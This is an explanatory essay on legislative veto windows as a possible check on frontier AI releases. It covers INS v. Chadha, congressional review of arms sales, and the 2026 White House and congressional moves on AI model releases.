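# Legislative veto windows as a check on frontier AI releases

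## What a legislative veto window is

A legislative veto window is a fixed period before an executive decision takes effect, during which the legislature may vote to disapprove it. If the legislature does nothing, the decision takes effect when the period ends. The United States Congress has had such a window for foreign arms sales since 1974, and it has others for nuclear cooperation agreements and federal agency rules.

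If Congress had the same power over artificial intelligence, it would have 30 days to disapprove the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). Release means making a model available outside its developer, whether to selected partners, to paying users or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whether the 30 days would be a real check depends a good deal on how Congress drafts the window, and even more on a 1983 Supreme Court decision that stopped Congress from using legislative vetoes without passing a law.

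### The parts of a window

The process starts with a notice. A statute requires the President or an agency to report a proposed action to Congress before carrying it out, and it specifies who must report, to which committees and with what information. When a company releases a model on its own authority, there is no government decision to report, so a law on AI releases would have to require one or make the company give the notice itself.

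A waiting period follows. The Congressional Research Service guide *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) lists the choices for drafting it. The law can count calendar days or only days when Congress is in session, and it can leave out weekends and holidays. Thirty calendar days that begin just before the August recess make a much shorter window than thirty session days, which can stretch over months. The law must also specify whether the executive may act in the meantime. Usually it may not, though Congress sometimes lets an action take partial effect while it deliberates.

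A waiting period gives legislators time but does not guarantee them a vote. Most bills never reach the floor of either chamber, often because a committee never takes them up. A serious window therefore includes a privileged resolution, which has special rules that let its sponsors force a vote. The Congressional Research Service's 2003 guide, *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures*, describes the usual process. The committee must act by a deadline. If it doesn't, the chamber can discharge it, which means taking the resolution away so that all the members can consider it. Discharge is automatic under some laws and requires a motion under others. On the floor, debate is short and amendments are not allowed.

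Omitting one fast-track rule can make the others ineffective. Two trade bills of the late 1990s limited debate on certain resolutions but provided no way to discharge the committee, so the fast track helped only resolutions that the committee already supported. The Congressional Research Service thought the omission was very likely deliberate. Each chamber may also set aside even a complete set of statutory rules, as it can its standing rules. The House does this by adopting a resolution from its Rules Committee, and the Senate by unanimous consent. A House majority can therefore take away the vote that the statute provides for, while in the Senate a single objection is normally enough to keep it.

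What the members vote on, these days, is a joint resolution of disapproval: a measure that must pass both chambers and get the President's signature, or survive a veto. If it fails, or if nobody introduces one, the decision goes ahead. (An approval requirement turns this default round, so that the decision dies unless the legislature votes for it.)

### The veto that Congress lost

For fifty years Congress had something stronger. The legislative veto proper let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the President's agreement.

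The legislative veto dates from 1929, when President Herbert Hoover asked for authority to reorganize the federal government and offered Congress a power of review in return. Congress accepted in 1932 with a law that let either chamber disapprove a plan. Under this and later laws, presidents submitted 115 reorganization plans and Congress vetoed 23, according to Justice Byron White's dissent in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court case that ended the practice. The same trade suited both sides during the Second World War, when Congress attached vetoes to more than 30 statutes giving the executive new powers, and again in the 1970s, when Congress wanted some control over emergency powers, arms sales and nuclear exports. White thought that without the veto Congress faced a "Hobson's choice" between the hopeless task of writing laws detailed enough for every case and handing over power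 it could no longer control.

By 1983 nearly 200 provisions contained some kind of legislative veto. Some vetoes required only a simple resolution of one chamber, while others required a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but never goes to the President.

The case concerned the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with a British passport who had overstayed his visa. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation on grounds of extreme hardship. The suspension was reported to Congress, where either chamber could veto it. Eighteen months later, three days before the deadline, a House subcommittee chairman called up a resolution to veto the suspensions of six people, including Chadha, out of 340 whose cases the committee had reviewed. Nobody had printed the text or shown it to the other members. The House passed it without debate or a recorded vote, and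 the immigration service ordered Chadha deported.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, held the veto unconstitutional. Congress can make law only by passing a text in both chambers (bicameralism) and presenting it to the President for signature or veto (presentment). Burger reasoned that the House vote was lawmaking in substance because it had the effect of "altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. Without the veto clause, only a new statute could have forced the Attorney General to deport Chadha. The framers also wrote explicit provisions into the Constitution where they wanted one chamber to act alone, as in impeachments and the approval of treaties. A seventh justice, Lewis Powell, agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court by passing judgment on six named people.

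White thought the majority had misread the arrangement. Under the statute, a deportable person could stay permanently only if the Attorney General, the House and the Senate all accepted it, which is much the same agreement that an ordinary law needs. He saw the Attorney General's decision as a proposal, so one chamber's refusal left the law as it was. The majority saw it as the completed use of a power Congress had already delegated, so undoing it required a new law.

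The opinion in *Chadha* concerned a one-house veto, but two weeks later, on July 6, 1983, the Court affirmed, without an opinion, lower-court rulings against both a one-house veto over natural gas pricing and a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules. White (1983), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council*, dissented again but called the outcome "hardly surprising". A concurrent resolution satisfies bicameralism but not presentment, so it can no longer bind the executive by itself, although a 2026 article in Just Security argues that *Chadha* left the question open for war powers.

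The Court struck only the veto clause from the immigration statute and left the executive's power to suspend deportations in place. Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress had repeatedly refused to let the executive use that power unsupervised, and that the Court was creating a law Congress had never meant to pass. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have generally followed the majority's approach in later cases. As a result, the executive mostly kept the powers Congress had delegated, without the vetoes attached to them.

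The U.S. Supreme Court also allowed waiting periods, endorsing in a footnote laws that make a decision wait while Congress considers passing a statute against it. Its example was the federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress suspended in 1973 during such a wait and later revised. The arms sale law now works this way because Congress amended it in 1986 to require a joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on arms sale disapprovals.

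### The arithmetic since 1983

With every seat filled and every member voting, the numbers look like this.

| Way of blocking a decision | Votes needed | Legal force since 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution | 51 senators or 218 representatives | None |
| Concurrent resolution | 51 senators and 218 representatives | None by itself |
| Joint resolution that the President signs | 51 senators and 218 representatives | Full |
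| Joint resolution over a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | Full |

The last row usually applies, because the decision under review tends to come from the President's own administration. Opponents then need 16 more senators and 72 more representatives than they would to pass a concurrent resolution. A President once needed 50 senators or 218 representatives to save a decision, and now needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote more generally in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the tariff case, that a power the courts read into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", since presidents have every reason to veto the attempt. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) highlights this passage.

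The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution, which comes to eleven or twelve calendar days. In a fixed 30-day window, both chambers would have to finish by about day 18 to be sure of the President's decision before the window closed, and that leaves no time to override a veto. Congress can write extensions into the law. Its 2017 act on Russia sanctions prolongs a 30-day wait while the President considers a resolution, and again after a veto. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether Congress may extend a waiting period this way.

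The Congressional Research Service describes four situations in which disapproval can still succeed: a new President supports overturning a predecessor's decision, the decision comes from a body outside the President's control, the President gives way for political reasons, or Congress has the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The first would rarely help block a model release, since a 30-day window would have to span an inauguration.

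How much power Congress lost in 1983 is disputed. In *Reassessing the Legislative Veto* (2021), the legal scholar Bradley challenges the claim that *Chadha* is a chief reason why presidents face so little constraint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) blames Congress for failing to use the veto effectively while it had one. The 23 rejected reorganization plans are evidence against that view, but the record on arms sales supports it. The Congressional Research Service found 172 concurrent resolutions against arms sales, none of which passed both chambers, though for years bare majorities would have been enough. The vote threshold matters, but lowering it would not by itself make Congress willing to use a veto.

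Congress has kept enacting vetoes that no court would enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* counted more than 400 new ones by 2005, most of which gave the power to a committee. A later survey counted nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, apparently including budget clauses that Congress re-enacts every year. Berry's *The Modern Legislative Veto* finds that the use of vetoes has grown since *Chadha*, especially in defense and foreign policy. Agencies have a practical reason to comply because the committees they would defy also control their funding.

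### Five ways a window can matter

If agencies sometimes obey a veto with no legal force, then blocking decisions cannot be all that these devices do. A window can have five effects:

- Stopping a decision, as Congress did with those 23 reorganization plans.
- Changing its terms. The executive drops a feature, adds a condition or gives an assurance to get the decision through. The Congressional Research Service points out that a waiting period gives members time to shape an action informally, without passing anything.
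- Delaying it. Every window delays a decision by its own length, so the interesting delay is whatever comes on top.
- Drawing out information. The law in Chadha's case obliged the executive to send Congress the facts and reasons behind every suspension of deportation.
- Putting legislators on record. Fast-track rules exist to make a vote possible, whether or not the resolution passes, and a recorded vote shows constituents where their members stood.

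A window can produce some of these effects without the others. The House resolution against Chadha stopped a decision until the courts stepped in, but it put nobody on record. A privileged resolution that loses on a roll call puts members on record but leaves the decision in place. A window is a meaningful check if it reliably produces some of the five effects and they would not have happened without it.

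A count of blocked decisions captures only part of a veto window's effect. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of May 2022, Congress had never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. But according to the same report, Congress enacted a joint resolution on a proposed sale to Jordan in 1985, and President Ronald Reagan postponed the sale because of it. A count of blocked sales leaves out that postponement. It also leaves out changes made before Congress is notified, when officials who expect to lose a vote can shrink a proposal or decide not to send it.

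The same gap in the record makes it easy to overestimate a window's effect. Officials revise and postpone plans for many reasons, and a sale that never reached Congress may have fallen through because of its price. Crediting the window requires more specific evidence, such as a difference between the first plan and the version officials finally sent, a concession dated just before a vote, or an admission from someone who was present at the discussions.

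## Who decides on frontier model releases in 2026

The legislative vetoes that Congress lost in 1983 applied to executive decisions, such as suspending a deportation. Releasing an AI model is a company's decision, and no federal statute requires the company to ask permission first. Even so, in June 2026 the Trump administration forced one developer to withdraw two models from public use and persuaded another to hold back a launch, both without a vote in Congress.

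### The developer's own process

A developer follows its own procedure. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It then tests the model against them, adds safeguards, and brings in outsiders to check the work before deciding whether to release the model and whether to use it internally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would have large developers write down and publish roughly these steps.

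California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The two main House proposals on frontier models would both override much of this legislation.

### The June order

The government's role starts with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a two-part review process.

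Classified tests measure a model's hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

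The 30 days of access are a maximum, so a single day would comply with the order. They come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and it contains no passing score and no procedure for rejecting a model. It sets no penalty for firms that decline to take part. One clause bars reading the order as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

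PPC Land reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, and that investors and other industry figures pushed back. Trump called off a signing event planned for May 21, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. He later signed the shorter version without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026).

The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the framework. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4 officials went through it with more than ten companies in a closed meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report on that meeting for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the framework covers only closed models. This leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, though their release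 is the hardest kind to reverse. The national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce shared the lead, according to the same report. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the administration had its framework in place, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models developed by Anthropic.

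According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the dispute began with a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. When the controls came, Anthropic could not identify foreign users or foreign employees in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

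Officials first told WIRED that they would allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. Two weeks of negotiation led to milder terms. On June 26 the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it rescinded the controls altogether. Anthropic said it had blocked the original jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to meet its commitments.

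The episode is good evidence of the consequences a firm can face for refusing a request, but weaker evidence of what happens to a firm that stays out of the pre-release review. Both models were already public, and the framework did not yet exist.

OpenAI's case is closer to a pre-release review. The company had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6, a new family of models, and what the models could do. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a "limited preview" for a small group of trusted partners on June 26. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. In a leaked memo, he described the controlled release as a departure from OpenAI's preferred method and hoped for a more "sustainable" approach to future launches. On July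 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the public statements and the Axios report.

Accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Lau and colleagues report that the White House vetted the partners, and Gao reports in Yicai that officials had to approve access one by one. If these last two accounts are right, officials were deciding who could use the model as well as when.

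Either way, the administration got a delay and a change in the terms of release within two weeks by asking for them. These are two of the effects a veto window is supposed to have.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never enacted. It grants that no single step would be enough. But it argues that officials now set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the public gets it, as a licensing office does. It sees the export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI complied with a request two weeks later, and in the center's view the July 8 green light made government approval a practice.

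The Center for American Progress is more concerned about favoritism. It gives hypothetical examples of what the administration could do because the rules are secret, such as naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

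People with different politics have made similar complaints. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a soft compliance system. In Ji's view, a firm cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

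The administration gives most of its answer in the order itself, which contains a voluntary framework and a clause against licensing. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president was still praising the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The companies take different positions. Anthropic objected to the way the government acted but not to the power itself. Amodei has proposed mandatory outside testing that would let governments block high-risk releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard. Google has suggested that an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favor open weights,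 oppose early restrictions on the models themselves.

A license usually means that a company needs permission and commits an offense if it goes ahead without it. OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission, but releasing a model without it is not an offense. The closest thing to a punishment is what happened to Anthropic, which had refused a different kind of request. The think tank treats it as certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, which is plausible, but nobody at OpenAI has given that as the reason for complying. The argument is also based on only two cases from a single month, which show that the government can delay a release by asking but don't establish that every frontier model now needs its approval.

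### The September Accord

Three months later, on September 29, Trump and six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The first deadlines came out of a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by that date, according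 to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the Accord nonbinding. The companies hire the auditors, and none of the December commitments requires a release to wait for an auditor, an official or anyone in Congress. The auditors could still matter a great deal, especially if one objects to a model shortly before launch.

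### What the two bills would require

The Great American AI Act came first. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft for comment on June 4, before introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, the catastrophic risks they assessed, the results, and the extent of outside involvement. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

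The report would be due "before, or concurrently with" the release. A company could therefore publish both at once, leaving outsiders no time to react beforehand. The largest developers would also undergo independent audits twice a year, but on a schedule not tied to releases.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part into a separate bill, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the report and its loose timing. A company that first releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could delay publishing the report if it sends a copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of that release. This exception might cover some limited previews.

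The bill would also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. This requirement registers the firm rather than licensing its models. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and must be renewed yearly. A developer without one would face a fine of $10,000 a day. The bill gives no grounds for rejecting a statement because a model is dangerous.

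The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack or help with a weapon.

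The process would begin with a provisional order, which would normally lapse after 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within ten days and get a decision within another 30 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding, and a federal court in Washington could review it. Because an order could also cover development and internal use, it could apply to a model before its release.

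The most important clause for the events of June makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other method. If the government had justified its export controls against Anthropic by citing a risk of that size, the clause would have made them much harder to defend. The clause would not cover restrictions based on a lesser danger. In practice, it also might not affect a polite request like the one to OpenAI, because such a request is already unenforceable without a court ruling.

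Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The Great American AI Act still appears to be a discussion draft in early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral in July. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

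### What Congress learns, and when

The June order does not require anyone to tell Congress that a company has submitted a model, what the tests found, or that a release is coming, though officials may brief members. Members' public response in 2026 was to write letters after the fact. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the legal basis of the export controls once the models were offline. Trahan summed up the June decisions as "No law. No process. No oversight." Shortly before the August 4 meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using to judge models and to question the grounds for the action against Anthropic.

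The bills would improve on this, though mostly after a release.

| Arrangement | What a company does before a release | What Congress learns | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | May give the government up to 30 days of access | Nothing by right | In effect, voluntary |
| White House Accord | Nothing tied to a particular model | No reported duty to inform it | Signed; first deadlines on December 31 |
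| Great American AI Act | Publishes a risk report, at the latest on release | A yearly report from a federal AI center, including on new security-relevant capabilities | Apparently still a draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Publishes a risk report, at the latest on release; keeps its registration current | Emergency orders within 3 days; a summary of them twice a year; a yearly report on safety incidents from 2028 | Apparently still in House committee |

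The three-day notice in the FRONTIER Act is the only item in the table that resembles the notice at the start of a veto window. Four committees would receive a copy of the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment. But the order would already be in force, and the bill doesn't provide for a vote on it. If Congress added one, a vote to disapprove an emergency order would put the model back on the market rather than block a release. The "congressional overrides" that the Center for American Progress recommends would also apply to restrictions, not releases.

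A resolution against a release would have to identify a decision for Congress to overturn. For GPT-5.6, the possible decisions are a request, a reported green light and OpenAI's own choice to launch, and none of them is a license or other act under a statute that Congress could undo. That would change if Congress passed something like the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would make federal testing a condition of release.

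## How Congress reviews arms sales

A large arms sale cannot go ahead until a U.S. official issues an offer or an export license. Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act makes the official wait while Congress decides whether to forbid that step, so a resolution against the sale targets a specific official action.

### From 20 days to 30

In 1968, Congress gave the President general authority to sell arms. Sales then grew quickly, and in 1974 Congress took back some control through the Nelson-Bingham amendment. The President had to report any offer worth $25 million or more, and Congress had 20 days to stop it with a concurrent resolution. The amendment already contained an exception for emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

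In 1976 Congress extended the period to 30 days and added a lower threshold of $7 million for major defense equipment, meaning the most expensive weapons, such as fighter aircraft and missiles. It doubled both thresholds in 1981. It switched to joint resolutions in February 1986, more than two and a half years after *Chadha*.

### One sale, step by step

In 2026 the State Department sent Congress Transmittal No. 26-76, a proposal for the U.S. Army to sell Greece defense articles and services worth about $80.1 million. The notice appeared in the Congressional Record.

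Governments may negotiate a sale for months or years before Congress receives formal notice, according to the Stimson Center's *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* (2026). By custom, the State Department informally notifies the two foreign affairs committees some weeks before the formal notice.

Whether a sale needs a formal notice depends on the buyer, the type of goods and the price. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the thresholds as of March 27, 2026. The close allies in the table are NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand.

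| | Close allies | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 15 calendar days | 30 calendar days |
| Major defense equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction, if the U.S. government is the seller | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms, if a company is the seller | $1 million | $1 million |

The $80.1 million sale to Greece was below the $100 million reporting threshold for ordinary defense articles sold to NATO members. Officials presumably had to report it because at least $25 million of it was major defense equipment.

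The notice goes to the Speaker of the House and to the foreign affairs committee of each chamber. Most of it must be unclassified, but officials can put some details in a classified annex if publishing them would clearly harm national security. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee has the notices printed for the whole Senate, and any senator can read an annex in the committee's office, according to the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026). The State Department also announces government-to-government sales on its website, a job it took over from the Pentagon in February 2026.

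For the next 15 days the government may not issue its Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which becomes the contract once the buyer signs it. If Congress does nothing, the Army can issue it on day 16.

Greece can still negotiate or walk away. Denmark dropped a proposed $8.5 billion purchase of Patriot air defense systems after Congress received notice of it in 2025. Congress can also stop a sale at any time before delivery by passing an ordinary law. If the contract has already been signed, the United States could owe money for breaking it and would probably anger the buyer. After the review window closes, the senior members of either committee can request another notice at least 30 days before the weapons ship.

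When a company sells directly to a foreign buyer, the process is nearly the same, except that the waiting period applies to the export license.

### Sales too small to report

Many arms transfers fall below the thresholds. The State Department's inspector general found more than 4,200 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 2017 and 2020, worth roughly $11 billion in total. According to the Stimson Center, they went through without congressional review while members of both parties were trying to stop arms sales to the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen.

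The center warns that higher thresholds would encourage officials to split a controversial sale into smaller ones. The figures from the Gulf don't show that this happened. The average transfer was worth about $2.6 million, far below any threshold for equipment, and many may have been routine orders for parts. But at least one member of Congress takes the risk seriously. *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025*, from his office, describes a bill with civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who knowingly structure sales to avoid reporting them.

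Davidson's bill would also raise the thresholds moderately. A rival bill, H.R. 3613, would raise them further and has made more progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 27 to 23, along party lines, in July 2025. Shetty (2025), in *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*, reports that the threshold for most countries would rise from $14 million to $30 million. Shetty also says the threshold for close allies would rise from $25 million to $105 million, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025) has those two figures in an amendment to section 25, which covers an annual forecast of sales. The Trump administration had asked for a threshold of at least $55 million for NATO allies.

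Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, called the bill one of the largest rollbacks of arms sale oversight in 50 years. Goodman also doubted that it would speed up sales, because most delays arise inside the executive branch. In *H.R. 3613, Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office expects that some sales would no longer have a waiting period and estimates administrative savings of less than $500,000 over five years.

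Inflation weakens the argument that raising the thresholds would roll back congressional review, at least for the $14 million threshold. Consumer prices have more than tripled since Congress set that threshold in 1981, so it would be close to $50 million today if it had kept pace. Even a $30 million threshold would cover smaller sales, in real terms, than the one Congress chose in 1981. Inflation has also added sales to the committees' workload for decades without a vote in Congress.

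LegiList's *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* shows no action on the bill since the committee vote, and the thresholds appear unchanged between March and December 2026.

### A clock that runs through recess

Neither a recess nor an adjournment stops the review periods, so one that begins on August 1 can run out before Congress returns.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has ten calendar days to act on a resolution before supporters can try to remove it from the committee, and some adjournments do not count toward those ten days. The review period for a sale can therefore end while the committee's ten-day count is paused.

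Congress was notified of 22 unclassified government-to-government arms sales in August 2024, a monthly record, according to Defense Archives' *United States Fiscal Year 2024 Arms Sales Set New Record*. The previous high was 17, in December 2023. Congress is usually away for part of both months, which is weak evidence that officials time notifications to avoid it. Demand was also at a record, and a few large buyers or a backlog could also explain the peaks.

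The 15-day window for sales to close allies is too short for Congress to be sure of finishing its work on a resolution to block a sale. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution by about day three to leave the President the usual time to sign or veto it within the window. But senators cannot move to discharge the committee until five days after they introduce the resolution for a government-to-government sale, or ten days for a commercial license. Unless the committee acts voluntarily and very fast, the President can let the window expire without signing or vetoing the resolution.

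Members can still pursue a resolution after the window closes. On September 25, 2024, senators introduced several against sales to Israel, which has the 15-day period, and the Senate voted on three of them in November. If Congress had enacted one, it could have stopped any remaining deliveries, as any other law against a sale could.

### Forcing a vote

In the Senate, a single member can force a vote. Once the committee's time is up, any senator who supports the resolution can move to discharge the committee from considering it. If that motion succeeds, another privileged motion brings up the resolution, which can't be amended. Debate is limited to one hour on the discharge motion and ten hours on the resolution, so senators can't filibuster either one.

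Most of these efforts end at the discharge motion. The Congressional Research Service's list of resolutions shows that between June 2017 and November 2024 the Senate rejected eleven such motions and set aside a twelfth. The least popular, against a sale to Turkey in 2024, had just 13 votes, but its sponsors still got all the senators present to take a position. (It is a slightly blurred record, since a senator can claim to have voted against the procedure and not for the sale.)

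In the House, a motion to take up a disapproval resolution is "highly privileged", so it goes ahead of most other business. But this applies only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported the resolution, and the Arms Export Control Act provides no way to discharge that committee. The House's general discharge petition is little help because it needs 218 signatures and the resolution must first spend 30 legislative days in committee, longer than the whole review period.

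House members introduced 17 disapproval resolutions between June 2017 and November 2024, and all of them stayed in committee. The House did vote on three Senate resolutions in July 2019. The day before, it had suspended its statutory procedure for the rest of that Congress and allowed only the Foreign Affairs chair, or someone the chair chose, to call up a resolution. The House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records the change. The House passed all three resolutions, so the change was not an attempt to protect the sales. But it let the majority choose which resolutions to vote on, and 19 others that the Senate had passed never got a House vote.

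A single senator can therefore get a vote on an arms sale, whereas even 217 representatives can fail to get one if the committee refuses to act. This makes the window a fairly reliable way to put senators on record but a poor way to do the same for representatives. It also makes a sale harder to block, since a House committee led by the President's party can stop a Senate-passed resolution without any committee member having to vote on it.

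### When a weapon changes after the notice

Officials could defeat the review by describing a modest weapon to Congress and delivering a better one. To guard against this, Section 36 requires the President to report to the committees if an item's technology or capability improves beyond what the original notice described. The requirement lasts for ten years after that notice, and the report must include a detailed justification and arrive at least 45 days before delivery. The report does not open a new window for disapproval.

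When an upgrade exceeds certain value thresholds, the government must notify Congress again and treat the upgrade as a separate sale, with a new waiting period and another chance for Congress to pass a disapproval resolution. The same rules apply to weapons that companies sell directly.

A sale can also come back to Congress when the order grows. Ireland's $8.7 million deal for 44 Javelin anti-tank missiles was below the threshold. When Ireland wanted to add 36 launch units in 2025, the US government notified Congress of the whole package, by then worth $46 million. In February 2025, the Trump administration used the upgrade provision to report another 10,000 artillery rounds for Israel, on top of a December 2023 sale.

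The rule depends on a fixed description of the product, so that officials can compare what they deliver with what they promised. AI companies often update a model after releasing it, which makes such a description both more necessary and harder to write.

### How many sales, and how many objections

The executive branch notified Congress of 117 government-to-government sales in 2025, worth $104.2 billion, and 129 in 2024, according to the Stimson Center. Congress therefore typically receives more than two notices a week, not counting commercial licenses.

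Members of Congress object to a small share of proposed arms sales. By May 2022, the Congressional Research Service had counted 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions of disapproval. Its next edition, which runs to November 21, 2024, lists 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions, 298 in all. The service warns that its list may have gaps, which might explain the missing concurrent resolution. Senators introduced more resolutions in 2025 and forced votes on several. No resolution of disapproval had blocked a sale as of March 2026, and there is no sign that one has since.

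The totals exaggerate how many sales have met resistance. Senators introduced 61 of the concurrent resolutions, more than a third of the total, on September 7, 1976. These covered sales ranging from missiles for Norway to torpedoes for Pakistan, and some look like duplicates. Twenty-two of the joint resolutions also came on a single day, in June 2019.

The year 2024 is a better guide. Members had introduced 16 joint resolutions by November 21, and the Senate voted on whether to discharge four of them. Even if each had concerned a different government-to-government sale from that year, they would have covered only one notice in eight. So most review periods expire without a resolution, let alone a vote. Some of this silence reflects agreement, because many notices are for spare parts, training or weapons for uncontroversial allies. Some may reflect objections that the committees had already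 settled privately with the State Department.

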